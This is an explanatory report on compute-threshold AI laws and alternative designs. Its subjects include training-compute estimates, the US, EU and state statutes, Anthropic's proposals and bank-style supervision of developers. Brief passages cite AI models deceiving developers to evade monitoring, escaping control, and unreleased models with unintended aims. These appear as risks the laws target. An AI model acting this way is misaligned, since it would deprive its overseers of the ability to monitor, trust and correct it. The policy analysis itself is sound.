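# Compute-Threshold Regulation and Relations Between Frontier AI Developers and Governments

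## Training compute and the laws that use it as a trigger

Compute-threshold regulation is AI law that singles out the most powerful models by the amount of computation used to train them. A government sets a threshold, measured in arithmetic operations, and any company that trains a model with more operations than that takes on extra duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting serious accidents to a public office. In practice, the rules apply to a small group of frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

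*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, recounts that US President Joe Biden put the first working compute threshold into Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and that President Donald Trump revoked the order on returning to office in January 2025. The European Union adopted its AI Act, with a lower threshold, in June 2024. California's legislature passed one bill with a compute threshold in 2024, which the governor vetoed, and another in 2025, which he signed. New York and Illinois have since enacted similarly worded laws. In June 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives published a draft federal law that would override much of this state legislation.

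Supporters and critics disagree about how compute thresholds affect relations between AI developers and governments. A threshold known in advance may make it easier for the two sides to deal with each other, or it may give them another thing to fight over. The effect depends largely on what the threshold measures and what legal consequences follow from crossing it.

### Counting the operations

The models these laws cover are very large collections of numbers called parameters. To train a language model, a developer feeds it text in short pieces called tokens, compares its prediction of the next token with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters to make later predictions slightly better. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this process takes. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is a single addition or multiplication in the number format that AI chips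 use.

People often confuse this total with the speed of the machine, partly because the abbreviations are similar (FLOP for the total, FLOP/s for the speed). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^26 FLOP, the figure in most of the American rules, would take about 10,000 of these chips running at top speed for a year.

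Some rules use computing speed, sometimes alongside a rule about total computation. Executive Order 14110 had a separate reporting duty for owners of very fast computing clusters. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which was vetoed, defined a "computing cluster" by a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second and, in the next paragraph, a "covered model" by a total above 10^26 operations. A cluster running at exactly 10^20 operations per second would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach that total.

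Nobody has to count operations one by one. A standard rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, adding another four.

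The formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. That is below all the thresholds, but training the same model on 24 trillion tokens would have put it just over the EU's 10^25. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to 3.6 × 10^25, so its developer would have duties in Europe but not under the American statutes. With 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, which exceeds both the EU threshold and the 10^26 used by California, New York and Illinois.

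Many large models now route each token through only a fraction of their parameters, and the formula counts only that fraction. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training compute would fall to 1.2 × 10^25, below the thresholds in the American laws but just above the European one.

Heim and Koessler point out that there is no standard method for measuring training compute. They don't think the details matter much, because the training compute of leading models has been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 20 percent error equals about seven weeks of growth. This is a fair point for the industry as a whole, but the error matters more for a company near the threshold, since the trillion-parameter model above exceeds 10^26 by only 20 percent.

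Legislators also had to decide which operations to include. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the first and by far the largest run. Later fine-tuning, which adapts the model to particular tasks or manners, usually added around 1 percent in 2024, and developers repeat it so often that measuring it every time seemed impractical. A recital to the EU Act instead counts everything meant to improve the model before release, including the generation of artificial training data. The three state laws count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which the model practises tasks and the training process rewards good results) and other material modifications as well as pre-training. In California and New York, a company is a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute on the model, so a start-up that lightly adapts someone else's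 giant model should not qualify.

Renting the chips for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million. This assumes that each chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the advertised top speed of Nvidia's H100, a common training chip. At that speed the run takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, which is a little over three months on 30,000 chips. The estimate leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, so developing such a model costs a good deal more. SB 1047 paired 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million, so its drafters seem to have had a similar sum in mind. Reaching the EU threshold would cost a tenth as much, about $14 million.

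### The six instruments

The state laws' terms in the table below come from the enacted texts of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315. The federal draft's terms come from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Heim and Koessler describe the duties under the revoked order and the EU Act, and Article 101 of the EU Act sets its fines. "Model weights" are a model's stored parameters, so anyone who steals them has the model. "Red-team tests" are deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave.

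| Instrument | Compute threshold | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Notify the government of current and planned training; report on the security of model weights; share results of red-team tests | None of its own; the order relied on the Defense Production Act | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
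| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; these duties began in August 2025 and the power to fine in August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
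| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Largely as in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents; file a disclosure statement | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Largely as in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 |
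| Draft Great American AI Act | Official summary gives no figure; the heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework and model reports; report incidents within 15 days; hire a federally licensed auditor | $1 million a day | Not law; a separate bill now carries the safety provisions |

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk" unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The American state laws include a compute threshold in their definition of a frontier model, so officials have no discretion over whether a model meets it.

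All three states then sort companies by size. Anyone who trains a model above 10^26 is a frontier developer and must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also write and follow a "frontier AI framework," which documents its procedures for managing catastrophic risk. In each state, the civil penalties for failing to publish or report apply only to large frontier developers, so a well-funded laboratory with little revenue would have to report incidents but would face no fine under those clauses for failing to do so.

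The events that trigger these duties are extreme. The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. New York and Illinois copied this definition almost word for word. The definition of a critical safety incident is just as narrow in places. Theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even without injury, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception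 and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The state laws also defer to the federal government in some cases. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. All three states allow developers to meet incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule, if the state has designated one. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page describes a yearly review of the definition of "frontier model," with the first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. The department can only recommend changes, so changing the 10^26 threshold requires a new vote of the legislature.

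Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page federal discussion draft on June 4, 2026. For three years, it would override state laws aimed at the development of AI models, but not general laws or state rules on how people use AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors then split up the package because filing it whole would have sent it to as many as eight committees. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026) covered on July 23 in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

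In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined bill could be ready for a floor vote in December. Democrats have since won majorities in both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills that the outgoing Congress doesn't pass will lapse when the new one convenes in January 2027. Saxena also describes the FRONTIER Act's obligations as depending on what a system can do. If that approach survives, the federal rule would lean towards a capability threshold (a tested level of ability) rather than a count of operations.

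### What each kind of duty asks of a company

The duties in the table differ in kind, so the table is not a scale from light regulation to heavy. A company may object strongly to one duty and not mind another.

Executive Order 14110 asked companies to report planned training to the government, so officials could in principle hear about a model before it existed. None of the three state laws obliges a developer to announce a particular training run. Most of the notifications they require come after something has gone wrong. The exception is a summary, normally due every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models that a large developer uses internally, which can include unreleased models. These summaries and the incident reports go to officials but are exempt from public-records requests.

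Publication reaches a wider audience and gives the company more control. The developer writes the framework and the model report, and may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security if it explains the redactions and keeps the full text for five years. The state laws accept a report included in a "system card," the technical document that leading developers already publish with a new model. The developer can publish the report on the day it releases the model. The added burden is small for a company that was already doing all this.

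The EU Act requires developers above the threshold to evaluate their models, even if they would rather not know the results. The state laws prescribe no particular test. They require a large developer to describe how it decides whether a model is dangerous, and to follow that description. This gives voluntary promises some legal force, but a company can limit its obligations by promising little.

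Illinois requires developers to undergo an outside audit, a duty that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first of its kind in the country. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must provide access to unredacted material and may not tie payment to the result. The auditor checks whether the company published what it had to publish and did what it promised in its framework. Under the federal draft, "independent verification organizations" would also judge whether the framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which is much harder to get right than a compliance check.

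Under a licensing system, a company needs the government's permission before it acts, and the government can refuse. None of the six instruments licenses developers, although New York's comes close in form. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the RAISE Act's section on registration, bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's identity, offices, main owners and contact people, along with anything else the regulator requires on its form. This is registration rather than licensing, because the section gives the regulator no grounds for turning down a company that fills in the statement properly. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. Illinois has nearly the same rule.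 The federal draft does include a licensing system, but it applies to auditors.

### The government bodies involved

Four federal bodies are important on the government's side, and their powers come mostly from laws unrelated to training compute. The Commerce Department administers export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models. CAISI still had no formal authorization from Congress in June 2026, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The National Security Agency intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government networks, so it has a professional interest in models that can hack. The Pentagon, the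 common name for the department that runs the US military, is a major customer for AI. The Federal Trade Commission enforces consumer protection and competition law and can investigate companies for unfair or deceptive practices.

Of these, CAISI would change most under the federal draft. It would receive incident reports, license the auditors and have an authorized budget of $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Its work on security standards would stay voluntary, so it would be asking companies for help while supervising their auditors.

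### What would count as cooperation, and what as conflict

Cooperation here means conduct that an outsider could in principle observe: a developer shares information with a government, allows it to test a model, or follows a rule that applies to developers. Conflict means lawsuits, refusals to supply information or access, sanctions (fines, cancelled contracts, orders that block a sale or release), and political campaigns to defeat a law or the people who wrote it. Arguing with a regulator in a public consultation doesn't count as conflict, because nearly every company does that with nearly every rule.

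A developer may file every report on time in California while paying for advertisements against a similar bill elsewhere. A single score that combined compliance with political opposition would hide this difference.

Some conduct is also hard to interpret. The California Legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice, so a framework that appeared after the law took effect may not be a result of it. If a state receives no incident reports, there may have been no incidents, or companies may not have reported them. A government can also pressure a company without leaving any public trace. To address this, the federal draft orders a study of how officials encourage or pressure AI companies over content moderation and other limits on expression.

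We can't learn much from the number of reports filed or lawsuits started without something to compare it with. We need to know whether developers share more information with governments, and whether the two sides fight less, than they would have if no legislature had written a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations into law.

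## The case for a public compute limit

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly argue that thresholds are an easy way to identify the models that need oversight. They say less about whether thresholds improve relations between governments and developers, so that part of the case depends more on inference, starting from the features that make training compute convenient to regulate.

### Why count operations?

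Heim and Koessler give the fullest defence. They argue that training compute is currently the best way to decide which models deserve a closer look, though they don't claim that it measures danger. In their view, compute's most important and most disputed feature is that it tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the computation used in training and a model's "loss," or how badly it predicts its data. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on practical tasks. More capable models can do more harm because criminals can put them to worse uses and more people rely on them.

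Each step in this chain holds only loosely. Some abilities appear to emerge suddenly even as loss falls smoothly, and larger models have done worse on a few tasks. The danger of an ability also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

Regulators can use compute as a measure before training begins, whereas better measures come too late. A developer has to reserve tens of thousands of chips for a large training run, so it knows the approximate size of the run before it starts, but it finds out what the model can do only afterwards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that by then the model may already have caused harm or been stolen. A rule based on planned compute, unlike one based on tests of the finished model, can require a developer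 to protect the model weights from the first day of training.

Compute is also fairly hard to manipulate. A developer could keep a model's score on a particular test low without making the model much less useful, but cutting training compute generally produces a worse model if the algorithms stay the same. Heim and Koessler treat better algorithms as ordinary progress, not evasion. That seems fair to the developer, but it doesn't help a regulator who wants to know about the resulting model.

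Outsiders can also check a developer's compute use. A cloud company that rents out chips can see how much computing a customer has used without seeing the model's design or training data. A capability test usually requires access to the model itself, which a developer may be reluctant to give. The compute check is weaker for a company such as Google, which trains models in its own data centres, because no outside cloud provider can confirm how much computing it used.

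Finally, better-funded developers tend to use more compute, so a high threshold exempts most start-ups and university researchers. If the threshold never changes, fewer of them will stay exempt as computing power gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the cost of a given training run falls tenfold in about seven years.

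*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists much the same features and considers what judges and regulators might do without a statutory threshold. In a lawsuit over harm caused by a model, a court could treat the scale of training as a sign that the developer should have foreseen the danger. A regulator could use it when assessing a threat to national security or estimating the effects of a proposed rule. Compute would then have legal consequences, but the developer wouldn't know in advance what amount would trigger them.

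### Compute decides who gets tested

Because compute is a rough measure of risk, Heim and Koessler propose a two-stage design. Crossing the threshold would only oblige a company to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks. The results would then determine whether the company must restrict the model. The principle is that a rough measure should trigger light, reversible duties, while a burdensome or irreversible decision needs better evidence.

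Suppose a country sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and a developer plans a training run of 2 × 10^26. The developer must tell the regulator about the run, secure the weights and test the finished model for dangerous abilities. If the model would be little help to a hacker or someone building a biological weapon, the developer can relax its precautions. If the model can carry out a serious cyberattack, it has crossed a capability threshold and restrictions on its release may follow. The compute rule requires none of this from a rival that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations.

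The EU AI Act comes close to this design, since developers can contest its presumption of systemic risk. Executive Order 14110 worked more indirectly, because it required companies to share the results of red-team tests but not to run the tests. Heim and Koessler expected the reporting requirement to push companies into testing anyway, because a developer with nothing to report would look irresponsible.

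Other regulators already use simple numbers as a first screen. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins some ecological assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks. Crossing either threshold means that someone has to look more closely, not that the site is poisonous or the platform harmful.

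Heim and Koessler would leave most AI law outside this system. A small model can infringe copyright or discriminate against job applicants, so they want rules on such harms to apply regardless of how much compute was used in training.

When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he questioned whether regulation should depend on the cost and size of training at all, rather than on a system's actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied that somebody still has to choose which models to test for those risks. Testing every new model would cost start-ups the most and would mostly involve models that nobody expects to be dangerous. Choosing models by their number of users or observed harm would spare start-ups, but those figures are available only after release. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to abolish thresholds, but a weaker one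 to someone who would use a different measure that is also available early, such as a company's research spending.

In the month of the veto, Newsom also asked three scholars to study how the state should govern advanced AI. The resulting paper, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools." It considers both computation, measured in FLOP, and downstream impact, measured in users, and advises legislators to choose between such measures according to what they want a rule to achieve. Disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting are separate interventions, so they can have different triggers. On that reasoning, compute would suit a duty to prepare before release, while the number of users would suit a duty to track harms that grow with adoption.

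Bommasani and colleagues also want governments to be able to update the threshold and to replace the measure if it stops working. SB 53's yearly review only partly meets this goal.

### How a threshold might improve relations

The sources make part of the argument about relations explicitly. Heim and Koessler value easily measured triggers because such triggers give companies legal certainty about which models the rules cover. Belfield adds that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, that they do so once or twice a year, and that compliance would cost a small fraction of their development spending. A company that knows its obligations early and can easily afford them has less reason to fight the rules.

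*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how US officials restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026, then lifted the restrictions within weeks through informal negotiations. It cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. It seems reasonable to infer that a statute with a numerical threshold would restrain officials further by making favouritism harder. Under a fixed threshold of 10^26, an official couldn't impose the duties on a disfavoured company's much smaller model or exempt a favoured company's larger one.

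That restraint applies mainly to deciding who is covered. In the two-stage design, somebody must still decide whether a test result is bad enough to justify a restriction, and an official who wants to favour a company can do so when making that decision. The threshold also does not stop a government from using other powers, as happened in June.

Defenders can also argue that a common rule makes openness safer for each company. If two developers' models both show worrying hacking ability and only one developer volunteers this to the government, that developer risks delay and bad publicity while its rival keeps selling. If the law requires both to report, neither puts itself at a disadvantage by being honest. Part of this argument comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026),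 that even one company retreating from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. That binding everyone would make companies more open is an inference from such arguments, and nobody in this literature has tested it.

The argument also assumes that rivals report equally well. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a reluctant developer could not easily game. A careful company that describes its problems in full could lose out to one that submits forty pages without substance. The regulator would therefore need enough expertise to recognise an empty report and enough power to reject it. An American law also would not bind Chinese competitors.

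Some evidence suggests that developers don't find the basic idea threatening. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* records that in May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute, as a starting point for governing superintelligence. That month, Microsoft also suggested that a compute threshold might be the best option then available for deciding which models to regulate. But a developer risks little by endorsing the principle when no bill sets a specific threshold.

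Companies also have to consider where a modest rule might lead. Belfield sets out a path from advance notice of a training run to a mandatory risk assessment and eventually to prior approval. Reports on data centres could become inspections, and sharing test results could turn into a government decision on release. Belfield would encourage participation by making access to the most advanced chips conditional on it. A developer that has read this might reasonably treat a simple notification form as the first stage of a licensing system and resist it. Defenders answer that oversight should tighten only as the risks do, but this reassures a company only if it trusts the people who will judge the risks.

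### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation that would give the government far more power than any of the six instruments described above (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Hot Air, 2026), a hostile opinion column, nonetheless lists them in detail.

Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or testers they license would examine models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block training, internal use or commercial release after a defined administrative process.

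Every frontier company would also have to give evaluators access like that of its employees, on the model of bank supervision. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. The wait is meant to keep humans involved as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. Under the last principle, a qualified agency (CAISI is the suggested candidate) could set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each one. It could block models that lacked the safeguards for their level of capability, even if they posed no imminent danger.

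The principles, as Hot Air and InfoCom list them, include no figure for training compute. They apply to frontier models and companies, and the agency would set capability thresholds for blocking. Amodei prefers this approach to capping how much compute a developer may use.

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed covering models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but only if the developer earned more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company wanted to review these criteria at least once a year and eventually move to capability thresholds, because it expected dangerous models to need less compute over time. Together, the June and November proposals resemble Heim and Koessler's two stages: compute and money determine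 which developers the rules cover, and capability determines what the government may stop. Combining the proposals is an inference, since the November principles don't depend on the June figures.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress between these two proposals would have given the government much narrower powers. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophic harm. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. These limits would make it hard for officials to punish a company they disliked, but also hard to stop a dangerous model quickly, which is why safety advocates objected. Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the draft. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls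 for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who liked the November essay but wanted to judge the company by the bills it supports.

The November plan would also give companies less certainty than a single national rule. In passages quoted by thezvi, Amodei wants federal law to mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and says compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. A developer that followed every federal rule could still face a stricter rule in California or a claim for damages.

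Anthropic has already voluntarily postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, and it plans to try waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. This gap fits the idea that companies will accept more restraint if their rivals must accept it too, though Anthropic may also just be starting with a small trial.

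### The politics of a round number

Nobody has discovered that danger begins at 10^26 operations, as Heim and Koessler acknowledge. They describe a choice between covering only models larger than any yet built, covering those at the current frontier as well, or going lower for a margin of safety. In 2024, the American executive order took the first approach and the EU took the second. A high threshold may miss dangerous models, while a low one burdens companies whose models turn out to be harmless. Where to set it is a political question because the answer depends on how much of each error a society will tolerate.

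David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained that Anthropic's draft bill, with its threshold of 10^25 operations, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that after Amodei's November essay, Sacks repeated that the threshold was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations used for leading models. At the rental prices used earlier, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million and 10^27 about $1.4 billion, so the threshold would reach companies with far smaller budgets than the leading developers. Large laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, so a rule presented as a restraint on the leaders might protect them from competition.

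Amodei replied, in remarks quoted by Hot Air, that the regulation Anthropic supports applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies." The June framework supports his claim, since a start-up that spent $14 million on a training run would have no duties under the framework unless it also met the revenue or research-spending test. A law that used only the 10^25 compute threshold would not protect that start-up, and Sacks's objection to such a law would be strong.

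Defenders can also say that every alternative involves a political choice. Someone has to decide how many users are too many, or how well a model must hack before the state steps in. A number in a bill at least makes the choice visible, which is why Sacks could attack 10^25. On this view, a threshold moves some of the conflict between companies and the state to the drafting of the law, where outsiders can watch, and leaves less to argue about each time a company finishes a model.

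How much discretion a compute threshold leaves officials depends on who can change it. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Secretary to update its technical conditions regularly, and the EU Act lets the Commission amend its threshold. Officials with that power can keep up with the technology, but they can also bring a particular company under the rules or let it out. Only the legislature can change California's threshold, which makes it harder to manipulate but also harder to correct. It is also unclear whether a correction should raise or lower a threshold. Transformer's article favours a threshold that rises as tests find nothing dangerous, while Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

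## The case for regulating large developers as companies

Legislators would have to correct a threshold less often if it measured something that changes more slowly than the size of training runs. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes measuring the company instead. Dean Ball, a policy writer, joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Under their approach, called entity-based regulation, frontier AI law would apply to large developers as businesses and cover all their risky activities.

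Ball and Ramakrishnan are also wary of laws that regulate particular uses of AI. A Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025 would have made companies write impact assessments for AI systems that materially affected someone's access to a job, a loan or medical care. They point out that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Customers can also do very little about a model that learned during training to deceive people.

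### A trigger measured in dollars

Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. It counts research on advanced models, trained on broad data, with the stated or foreseeable aim of matching or exceeding typical human reasoning across many subjects. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and they would also consider a test based on computing costs alone.

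Developers can change how they train models from one release to the next, so a FLOP count may end up measuring the wrong thing. The list of companies that can afford to compete at the frontier changes more slowly, and legislators with no technical training can understand it. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore expect a trigger based on spending to need far fewer updates than one based on compute.

As computing power gets cheaper, a fixed spending threshold lets companies train larger and larger models without crossing it. At the rental prices used earlier, $1 billion buys about 7 × 10^26 operations, and that number will grow. A fixed compute threshold has the opposite problem, because it gradually covers smaller companies. The weakness of a spending threshold matters a lot if any model above a certain level of ability is dangerous, but less if the main worry is whichever company is furthest ahead,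 since staying ahead is expensive.

*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) turns the idea into a draft federal bill, with a threshold of $1 billion in spending over the preceding 36 months. A company that spent $400 million a year for three years would meet this threshold but not the one in the Carnegie paper. The bill counts only past spending, and a newly covered developer has 120 days to publish its safety framework after its audited accounts first show that it has met the threshold. A fast-growing company could train and release a powerful model in the meantime. The phrase "plans to spend" closes that gap, though regulators would then depend on what the company tells them about its plans.

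### Risks that begin inside the company

If a developer guards an important algorithm badly and a foreign government steals it, a rule about models may not apply, because the developer may not have trained a model with the algorithm yet. Such a rule also wouldn't cover a company that fails to vet an employee who later sabotages its security systems, or one that quietly abolishes the committee meant to prevent such failures.

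Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models. One is very good at carrying out long tasks on its own but has no secret knowledge about biological weapons, while the other is much weaker but has that knowledge. Each might look acceptable when tested separately, but the danger would come from using them together. A developer could also use an unreleased model to monitor the company's security or build its next model. If the unreleased model has aims the developer didn't intend, the damage could spread through the company before any customer sees a product.

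A law with a compute threshold can cover some of these risks, as the state rules on internal use show, but only at companies with a large enough model. Ball's bill would require any company above the spending threshold to describe how it manages risks from internal use, who may authorise a training run, and what would make it stop one. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce these duties.

Regulating the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their models, and requiring a full report after every small change would be unreasonable. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies they have found, with an extra report whenever they make a decision that could greatly increase either.

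Regulating large developers as companies also helps their relations with the government. If a law applied only to models with a proven dangerous ability, developers would have a reason not to test for one. A company that the law already covers has less reason to avoid testing, although it may still worry about what officials will do with the results.

### What bank supervision suggests

Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI service with hundreds of millions of users is more like a bank's product than a drug, because attackers keep finding new ways to misuse it and the developer has to keep defending it. What a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory doesn't usually make that drug more dangerous, but a bank can make a safe product risky overnight by mismanaging the rest of its business.

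The comparison doesn't settle how strict the law should be. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention options ranging from public disclosure to something like the oversight of nuclear power stations, and endorse none of them. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, argues for supervising developers the way banks are supervised. A developer could train a model above a compute threshold only if it accepted supervision. Officials could then read its internal documents, interview its staff and sit in on meetings. They might start with informal advice, but they could also delay a release, order changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

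American bank supervisors already work in a similar way. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) describes dedicated teams that continuously monitor a single large bank. Most of what they tell the bank isn't legally binding, but the bank usually complies. Supervisors rate it from 1 to 5 every year, and a poor rating can lead to higher insurance premiums or a blocked merger.

Supervisors can also notice when a bank obeys a numerical rule but defeats its purpose. Early international capital rules treated credit lines of up to a year as free of risk, but not longer ones. Banks responded by offering many credit lines that lasted just under a year. The public couldn't see this, but two supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York did, and wrote about it. An official who knew an AI developer well might notice a series of models all trained with just under 10^26 operations.

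A developer benefits from having a regulator who already understands its business. If the company finds something alarming halfway through a project, it could call an official it has known for years, and it would have reason to be honest because it will need to deal with the same office again. Wills expects companies that share information readily to earn lighter oversight. If contact begins only once a model is finished, the first serious conversation may take place when delay is most expensive.

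The failure of Silicon Valley Bank is a reason not to expect too much from this arrangement. The bank quadrupled in size within a few years, and 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured. Its long-term bonds lost value as interest rates rose, but the rules let it leave those losses out of its regulatory capital until it sold the bonds, so it appeared to be well above the legal minimum. When its own risk models gave unfavourable results, it changed their assumptions. According to Tarullo, supervisors focused on the bank's procedures for managing the risk of running short of cash and paid too little attention to how much cash it could raise. They were also slow to act on the problems they found. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

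An AI supervisor could easily make the same mistake, since a safety framework mostly describes procedures. Officials might confirm that a developer ran every test it promised but miss what the results meant. But Tarullo cautions that outsiders mostly hear about supervision when a bank fails, and that studies of larger groups of banks suggest supervision has made the banking system safer overall.

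Close relationships between supervisors and companies can also cause problems. AI companies can pay officials far more than the government does, and Wills accepts that supervisors may become too deferential to the companies they oversee. Politicians can also push for leniency. In 2006, members of Congress from both parties attacked proposed guidance on risky commercial property lending. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many after heavy losses on such loans.

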